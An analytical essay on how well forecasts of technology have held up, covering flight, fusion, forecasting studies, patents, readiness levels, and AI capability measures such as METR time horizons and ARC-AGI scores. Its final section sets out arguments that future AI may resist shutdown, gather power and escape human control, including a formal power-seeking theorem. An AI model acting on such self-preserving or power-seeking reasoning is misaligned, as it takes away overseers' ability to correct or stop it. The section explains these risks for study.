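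Reference classes made people too pessimistic about flight and too optimistic about fusion. In 1900 the public grouped believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion, and half a century later physicists expected fusion power to succeed as quickly as the bomb had. In both cases, the resemblance behind the comparison turned out not to matter. Reference classes were more useful for predicting dates, especially when forecasters drew them from the same technology's past. Anyone who saw in 1975 that the fusion power Bhabha had predicted still didn't exist, and so expected later deadlines to slip, would have been right about the 1990 and 2012 deadlines.

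### What made some claims easier to judge

Physicists in 1941 understood most of what happens in a uranium bomb and mainly lacked good values for a few quantities, above all the fission cross-section. By measuring it, they learned a great deal about a device they could not test. The theory of wings was much weaker, so the Wrights used a wind tunnel. Fusion researchers still estimate confinement from a formula fitted to past machines. In chemistry the basic laws are known, but applying them can be too hard. CBN's calculations, for example, could not determine which bond would break.

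A design is also less likely to work the more uncertain steps it depends on. If it depends on twenty independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, it has a 12 per cent chance of working. The uranium bomb was close to having one uncertain step and molecular manufacturing is closer to having twenty, though a designer who can replace a failed reaction with another has better odds than this arithmetic suggests.

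The Wrights could test a wing, a propeller and a chain drive separately and then combine the results. A fusion researcher cannot do this with a plasma, because its heat losses depend on the size of the whole machine. Separate tests matter most where theory is poor. The bomb's designers could do without a small version because a good theory let them predict the bomb's behavior from measurements of nuclei.

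Some failures are also easier to learn from. After a bad glide, the Wrights usually had only repairs to make, and CBN's operators can see each mistake in the next image. NIF's failure took a decade and a lot of money to fix. A sceptic can fairly ask for more tests when failure is cheap and visible, but people have to rely more on calculation when each failure costs billions. To judge whether the atmosphere would burn, they had to rely on calculation entirely.

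### Forgotten failures

Writers retell Newcomb's mistake because aeroplanes turned out to work. They seldom write about the times an expert correctly told an inventor that a machine would not work. Suppose inventors propose 1,000 machines, experts dismiss all of them, and 20 eventually work. The experts were right 98 per cent of the time, but a book of famous errors would include only the 20 machines they were wrong about.

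Selection also works against enthusiasts, because people repeat old predictions of flying cars and moon colonies as jokes. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting works usually list a few forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly.

The five cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Two of the five machines worked as proposed, but that fraction reflects which debates people still find interesting. A single case can show how a standard fails, but measuring how often it fails requires collecting forecasts without regard to how they turned out and scoring them all.

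### How often technology forecasts came true

Fewer than half of the predictions Wise examined had come true or were coming true. Accuracy varied widely across his 18 fields. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* gives a range from 18 per cent, for 22 forecasts about housing, to 78 per cent. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, so sceptics cannot assume that predicting no change is safer. People predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves.

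Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45 per cent averaged at least "Okay", the threshold for counting as accurate. Forecasts of business computers and direct satellite broadcasts scored well, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored badly.

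Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013) and Mullins (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018) scored dates more strictly. They counted a forecast as right if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. This margin grows with the length of the forecast. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003, but one made in 1970 for 2000 could be nine years out.

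The highest score comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted as existing if there was a tested system, a product on sale or an experimental product in use, and partly correct forecasts earned partial credit.

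*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports on a project in which the consultancy Arb Research scored the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under half |
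| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast's span | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, 10 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's span | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in use, with partial credit | 76% |
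| Karnofsky | 389 clear predictions by three writers | Scorers' judgement, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | Clarke 47%, Asimov 44%, Heinlein 32% |

These percentages measure different things. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, so they counted one that arrived ten years early as a success, while Mullins would have counted it as a failure. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' conditions. If a forecaster had written that a weapon was possible by 2020 given enough progress in some field, the judges scored the plain statement that it would be available. This method can count a sound conditional claim as an error, or a cautious guess as a full success. They published their scores in 2018, two years before the forecasts' target date.

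In the military set, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 87 per cent on average, while those about physical technologies such as weapons, vehicles and protection scored 65 per cent. Kott and Perconti report a similar split in Albright's results, with about 80 per cent right for computers and communication and less than 50 per cent elsewhere. Albright suggested that this was because steady trends in the cost and performance of computers were already visible in 1967. If so, figures of merit partly explain the difference. The five machines in the cases are physical technologies, the group that forecasters predicted less accurately.

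The studies differ on how well experts forecast. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the later data that Mullins collected, quantitative trends did better on both. About two thirds of the events predicted from trends had happened at some time, compared with one third of those predicted by experts. The trend forecasts got the date right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the expert forecasts. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so these results mostly reflect the performance of one group of experts.

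Both studies also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This is consistent with the history of fusion, because a researcher can measure an error in years only for an event that has happened. Mullins had event dates for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. A forecast of a fusion plant by 1990 would have no event date, so it would not count as too early.

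### Why scorers disagree

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that his predictions are 86 per cent accurate. The blogger Dan Luu scored a list of them as written and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 per cent. The gap comes from how generously each scorer reads a prediction and whether he counts it as a success if it is roughly right or a few years out, not from the choice of statistical method.

Luu also thinks the scores for the science fiction writers are too high, because they leave out near misses and count some statements that hardly predict anything as correct. Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong lowers Clarke to 40 per cent, Asimov to 35 and Heinlein to 28. A reader of Karnofsky's post complained that one prediction was scored too harshly. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the scorers marked this wrong, although Yuri Gagarin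 reached orbit twelve years later. Whether Heinlein was right depends on whether "space travel" means one cosmonaut or paying passengers, which he didn't specify.

The share of predictions that came true also means little unless we know how confident the forecaster was. Muehlhauser worked this out for Kahn and Wiener, who gave odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 for a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. The most likely of these had a chance of about 83 per cent, so the 100 innovations on the main list must have seemed more likely still. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the main list. Only about 45 per cent of it came true, which suggests extreme overconfidence. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but points out that being right about 40 to 50 per cent of interesting, uncertain predictions could still be useful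 to someone who knew to discount them.

Whether 45 per cent is good depends on how hard the forecasts were. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, assuming that the event was equally likely at any point in a 59-year period. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, was not convinced by this baseline. The baseline assumes that the event happens, which was in doubt for human hibernation. It also treats predicting a slightly larger world population as no easier than predicting a new kind of engine. The study's conclusion that every method beats guessing is even weaker. After outliers were removed, experts were right 17 per cent of the time. The statistical test could not show that they were worse than chance, but this is not evidence that they were better.

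The studies show that confident forecasts of when a physical technology will arrive have often been wrong, and a reader who knows nothing else should probably give such a forecast less than an even chance. The studies provide much less evidence about feasibility, because a technology can be feasible even if it doesn't arrive by the forecast date. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, suggests that futurists have done better on feasibility than on dates, and that elite opinion has usually underestimated what would become feasible. This is an impression from reading history, and nobody has yet tested it systematically.

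### Patents for machines that nobody has built

Patent examiners have to judge unbuilt devices without an agreed historical success rate. In the United States, an inventor can get a patent without having made the device, but the application must explain it well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it without "undue experimentation". In assessing this requirement, called enablement, courts consider how predictable the field is, how much the patent claims, and how much guidance and how many working examples it gives.

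A patent application may also contain prophetic examples, which describe experiments nobody has done and the results the inventor expects. The inventor must not write them in the past tense. This is a sensible rule for anyone who writes about future machines, because it lets them include predictions without presenting them as results.

The enablement standard is strict about conditional claims. A patent application for an elevator cable with a strength of 100 GPa should fail if it doesn't explain how to make the fibre, even if its mechanics are good. The Wrights had a stronger case when they applied in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight. Their application covered a way of controlling a flying machine that they had already used on gliders, and it did not depend on an engine.

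The patent office does not normally ask for a working model, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion. In the 1980s the inventor Joseph Newman sought a patent for a machine that supposedly gave out more energy than it took in. The National Bureau of Standards tested it and found that it gave out less, and in 1989 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of a patent. An examiner who doubts an ordinary application must first give a reason. Conflict with the conservation of energy is a sufficient reason, and the burden of proof then shifts to the inventor. This applies the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, except that a well-tested law determines what counts as extraordinary.

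All these rules are for deciding whether an inventor has disclosed enough to deserve a temporary monopoly. They do not measure how likely the device is to become available. Many patented machines are never manufactured because they cost too much or nobody wants them. An examiner may also correctly refuse an application for a machine that someone else works out how to build twenty years later.

### NASA's nine readiness levels

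NASA has a different problem. It must avoid building a spacecraft around a part that isn't ready, so its engineers grade each technology by what people have already done with it:

1. Researchers have observed the basic principles.
2. Someone has worked out a concept or an application.
3. Analysis and experiments support the critical function.
4. A component works in the laboratory.
5. A component works in a realistic environment.
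6. A prototype or model works in a realistic environment.
7. A prototype works in space.
8. The finished system has passed its tests.
9. The system has worked on a real mission.

The scale carefully records partial demonstrations. It distinguishes a component that works on a bench from one that works in the cold and radiation of space, while a phrase such as "proven technology" would cover both. It also shows a project manager which tests remain.

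A technology readiness level describes past work, but the chance that the technology will arrive depends on the work that remains. In late 1941 the atomic bomb was at about level 2 or 3, less than four years before it was used. Tokamaks had produced hot, confined plasmas by 1969, but 57 years later none has sold any electricity. The steps between levels differ in difficulty and cost, and each needs funding. A technology also doesn't have to go through them in order. The uranium bomb, for example, was first used without a full test.

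Readiness levels can still improve forecasts by defining what it means for a technology to arrive. Kott and Perconti chose level 8 as their main test of whether a military technology existed, rather than level 9, because a weapon might be ready but never be used in battle if no war broke out. A forecaster could likewise choose a level in advance. "Fusion power is coming" is too vague to score, but "a 30 per cent chance that a complete fusion plant will pass its tests by 2040" gives a probability, a date and an event that both sides can check.

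## Claims about what future AI systems will be able to do

Fusion engineers can state in advance what a power plant must do to pass its tests, but people who forecast AI often disagree about what a system would have to do to count as generally intelligent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the ARC Prize foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is an ability humans already have.

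### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, as birds showed that flight was. It also shows how little energy general intelligence can require. ARC Prize puts the brain's power use at 20 watts, so a person's brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours during 90 minutes of puzzle games, or about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity.

The brain is not a digital computer, and some philosophers have argued that the difference matters. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. In 1961 John Lucas used this theorem to argue that a human can see that such a statement is true while a machine cannot. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that this argument tacitly assumes a program on a real computer is a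 perfect formal reasoner, when it may be closer to a person, who can function despite making mistakes. John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 does not count against capability claims either, because it puts no limit on what a computer can do. Searle held that a computer could behave exactly like a human and still understand nothing.

The brain's existence doesn't settle how to build an AI system with similar abilities. One plan is to scan a brain and simulate it. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was one of the few methods for which someone had argued convincingly that hard work would be enough, without new ideas. The leading AI systems of 2026 were built differently, much as aeroplanes were built without flapping wings.

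An AI system's score on ARC Prize's test gives little information about cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The best run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under the test's standard rules cost $26,098, enough to pay people for about 2,000 attempts.

The human brain is evidence that a physical system can be intelligent, but not of when people will build one. That evidence was just as strong in 1955, when four researchers, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language and abstraction. Computers at the time were very limited, and the IBM 701, which one of the organisers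 had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Even if the conjecture was right, it gave them no reason to expect such an advance in two months.

The human brain proves only that human-level ability is possible. A claim that machines will far surpass people needs further evidence, just as the existence of birds did not show that an aircraft would break the sound barrier.

### Dreyfus and the limits of written rules

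In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI research in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. Most AI programs of the time followed rules that people had written. Dreyfus argued that human understanding depends on context and on unconscious processes that such rules do not capture.

Most readers of the sentence "She put the glass on the table and it broke" assume that the glass broke. A programmer can add a rule that glasses break more often than tables, but the rule fails if the table is an antique and the glass is steel. The program then needs a second rule about when to apply the first, and a third about when to apply the second. Dreyfus developed this regress in his later work. People avoid it because they usually see what matters in a situation without consulting any rule.

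Dreyfus also argued from a reference class, that of earlier AI projects. They had repeatedly begun with an early success, followed by grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" but note that people at the time had good reasons to ignore them, since Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting the experts.

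Dreyfus also wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that in the long run researchers would have to think of "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers could beat any human at chess, had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could produce understandable translations of most passages. Language models now routinely resolve sentences like the one about the glass. They run on digital computers but learn how context works from enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to write the rules. Dreyfus was right about the method of his day, but he should not have extended his conclusion to every digital machine. Newcomb made a similar mistake about aeroplanes. Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues give this little weight because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit.

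### An exponential argument against language models

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this procedure was doomed. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

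P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Better training helps only up to a point, because cutting the error rate tenfold allows an answer only ten times as long with the same chance of being correct. The argument is strong because it covers every model that writes one token at a time, whatever its size or training data. LeCun said that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

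The arithmetic is correct, and is the same as for a hundred-step molecular build. The weak premise is that a model cannot recover from an error. If a model notices and repairs 999 of every 1,000 errors, the effective e falls to one in a million, and the 10,000-token answer is correct 99 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes models that write private reasoning before they reply or use a tool, which gives them a chance to find a mistake before it reaches the answer. By late 2026 such models were finishing software tasks that take a human expert about a week.

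A defender of the argument could reply that training models to reason and check their work was the major redesign. That would save the argument by narrowing it to models that cannot correct themselves.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit representations of objects and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra had written out the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact, code-like notation. If he meant that designers must build the symbols in, the result supports him only if OpenAI did so, and Marcus acknowledged that outsiders know little about how Astra works. His argument never implied a limit on what language models could do if it allows them to invent their own symbols.

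Marcus has also made a claim that is easier to score. At the end of 2024, he made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about how AI would do on ten tasks. As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

### What 95 predicted dates had in common

Famous arguments like these are a biased sample. Armstrong and colleagues also used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled from a search of online literature. It held 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave dates for when AI would be developed.

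Armstrong and colleagues sorted predictions by what they claimed: a date or outcome, a scenario, a plan, or a general statement about the field, such as an impossibility argument. They also sorted them by the support offered:

| Kind of support | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal model | Physical facts that determine an outcome |
| Non-causal model | Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip |
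| Outside view | Grouping AI with earlier technological revolutions |
| Philosophical argument | Lucas on Gödel |
| Expert judgement | The Dartmouth proposal |
| Non-expert judgement | A famous physicist's opinion about AI |

Most predictions that gave a date for AI relied heavily on personal judgement. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predicted dates and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

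A spread that wide is evidence that the predictions are unreliable, even before anyone knows the right date. If the dates followed a bell curve centred on the true date, with a standard deviation of 26 years, about 70 per cent would still miss by more than a decade. The result does not show that experts know nothing about AI, because people with striking views may be more likely to publish a date, and the study compared dates for an event that happens at most once.

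This last point may explain the poor performance. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, gives quick feedback and breaks into smaller problems. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AGI in 2040 may never learn anything from the result. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which yields to more work, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. Managers can estimate grind fairly well. As an example of insight, Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle since the nineteenth century, and asked how anyone could predict when somebody would solve it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved it in 2026.

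Armstrong and colleagues divided Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, from his 1999 book, into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed them in random order, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. The volunteers rated 42 per cent of the assessed statements true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific claims. Assessments that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. His model, which extended exponential trends in computing, did much better than his judgement of his own record, and the researchers recommended trusting the model more than Kurzweil himself.

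### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that AI forecasters now extend most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where it has no reliable times.
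2. It runs an AI agent on each task six times.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the horizon and b a number that sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

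A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The model's odds of success vary between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster.

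METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. It has grown faster since. *Task-Completion Time Horizons* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks were too few and too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) therefore provided an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

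### What the trend assumes

If a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000, the horizon must double 5.6 times to grow fiftyfold from a week to a year. Models would reach a year-long horizon in mid-2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in late 2029 at the older pace of 196 days.

This calculation assumes that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty in the same way all along the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows yet whether difficulty also levels off or rises sharply somewhere between tasks that take a week and tasks that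 take a year.

The 2028 date also depends on the measurements being sound. The trend has proved more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the 2028 date by only about four months. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. This possibility is more worrying because it could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test it.

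Other tasks give different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems, estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, compared with about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The doubling time was similar, at 4.8 months.

The hardest assumption to check is that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to other work. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models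 might therefore reach a year-long horizon on software tasks on schedule and still be unable to choose a good research direction.

METR's trend describes past progress without explaining what caused it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing such trends by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. They thought Moore's law would have survived most changes short of the collapse of technological civilisation. METR's trend looks more fragile because its recent pace depends on how quickly a few companies expand their spending and training. A financial crisis in 2024 might have changed it.

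### Forecasts with deadlines in 2026

Some people have used the trend to make forecasts precise enough to score. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives its author's earlier forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. METR's November update found a horizon of a working week, which is at the top of the range, though METR had by then changed the tasks. One result there is not a serious failure, because even a good forecaster should expect results at or above the 80th percentile one time in five. But the median was too low even after being raised from the long-run trend, which implied less than 20 hours.

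Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted early in 2026 that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI speeding up AI research until it produces superhuman systems. Many readers dismissed its timeline as too fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged progress to be several months ahead of the scenario, citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is one person's reading of one measure, and the scenario's most dramatic events were still in the future.

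These forecasts are too few to give a success rate. They differ from the predictions in the 2014 study because the forecasters named a quantity that other people measure and learned within months how their forecasts were doing. The two numerical forecasts were also too cautious, unlike most of the missed dates for fusion.

Fusion researchers have a target derived from physics, Lawson's condition, but no theory establishes how long a time horizon amounts to general intelligence. A week, a year and a human career are natural milestones, but METR's method does not imply that a model changes in kind when it reaches one.

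### How quickly ARC-AGI fell

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure general ability more directly. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, designed them around problems that people find easy and that a system cannot solve from memory. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2024) described its competition as a way to test whether AGI needed new ideas.

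*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people without special training solved each task in version 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of about 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest reasoning models. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent by December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, eighteen months after o3's result.

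Version 3 replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, and the table shows how scores have changed since. A test setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the games and determines what the model can remember between moves.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup with the provider's memory features |
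|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score comes from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026), the May score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the standard score for November from Faisal.

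Before the launch, ARC Prize, which designed the test, predicted that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than a person. It had tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many moves people take. The prediction failed within six months, when ARC Prize reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, with the provider's memory features, had used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels.

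### A real ability or a test that missed its target

One reading is that the models acquired the ability the test was meant to measure, since they learned unfamiliar games efficiently. The same systems were also succeeding on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises the gap between Astra's best score without memory features, 62.7 per cent, and its 99.9 per cent with them. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with these features. The setup clearly matters, but it cannot explain the rise from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, because both scores came from the standard setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*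 also reports that Chollet considers general memory settings fair if a company offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for the test.

A more serious doubt is whether a system needs general intelligence to do well on ARC-AGI. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Such a small model is hardly more generally intelligent than o3, which scored about 3 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran without internet access on limited hardware and scored 87 per cent on version 2 and 76 per cent on version 3. Frieder attributes these scores to a combination of many design and training choices. More than 8,000 teams entered the competitions in 2026, and so much effort aimed at one format can produce methods that work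 mainly on that format.

The games also have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, as ARC Prize points out, which makes them much more orderly than most of life. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the result. According to Faisal, it plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

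Both readings are partly right. Anyone who thought in March 2026 that models could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar game was wrong, however intelligence is defined. But it was always an assumption that models that could learn such games could also acquire any human skill, and METR's judgement tasks suggest that this is false for at least some kinds of work. People can still disagree about what a perfect ARC-AGI score measures, unlike Lawson's condition, which determines whether a plasma ignites.

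### Lower bounds and upper bounds

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol played the games so badly. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but the model was the same in both runs, so the lower score was not the limit of its ability.

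This follows from what it means to say that a model can do something. Let S(m, s) be the score of model m in setup s, where a setup includes the instructions, tools, memory and time that the model gets. The most the model can do is

A(m) = max S(m, s) over all setups s.

Any single score is a lower bound on A(m), the highest score across all setups. Establishing an upper bound would require trying every setup, including those nobody has thought of. For the same reason, it is harder to prove that a machine is impossible than to prove that it is possible.

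A test result sets a lower bound on a model's ability only for the tasks in the test. If the answers were in a model's training data, a high score shows that it can remember them. A single success may be luck, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs. If a model passes nearly everything, the test can't distinguish it from a much stronger one, which is why METR had to add longer tasks.

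A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger the harder the testers tried. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model has some ability or lacks it. If a quick test would reveal the ability 30 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the observer's estimate that the model has it to 41 per cent. If a team with good tools and several months would reveal it 90 per cent of the time, their failure lowers the estimate to 9 per cent. Even the stronger result applies only to the model tested. For example, GPT-5.5's score of 0.43 per cent in May was a poor guide to what OpenAI would release in September.

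## Claims that future AI systems will be dangerous

Even exact knowledge of what an AI system of 2030 could do would not be enough to predict what it would try to do. Some people claim that AI systems more capable than today's could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. They base this on theoretical arguments about idealised agents, laboratory experiments with present models, and incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for.

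### Why most goals might make power useful

The theoretical argument is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal. A machine built to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none after somebody switches it off. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. It leads to catastrophe only in combination with other premises:

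1. People will build systems that choose actions by their expected effect on some lasting goal.
2. For most such goals, staying in operation and gaining power are useful.
3. Developers cannot reliably give a system goals that would make it accept human control.
4. Some such system will be able to defeat the people and machines that try to stop it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a formal version of the claim about power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, knows where each action leads, and follows the policy that earns the most reward in the long run. In a simple case, the agent stands at a fork. One branch leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to k different final outcomes, from which the agent can choose. If it cares only about where it ends up, it accepts shutdown only when that is the best of all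 k + 1 outcomes. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, then

P(avoids shutdown) = k/(k + 1),

which is 90 per cent for nine outcomes and 99 per cent for 99. The theorem itself does not need a random draw. Take any list of rewards and assign it to the states in every possible order. If the environment has the right kind of symmetry, the best policy keeps more options open in most of those orders.

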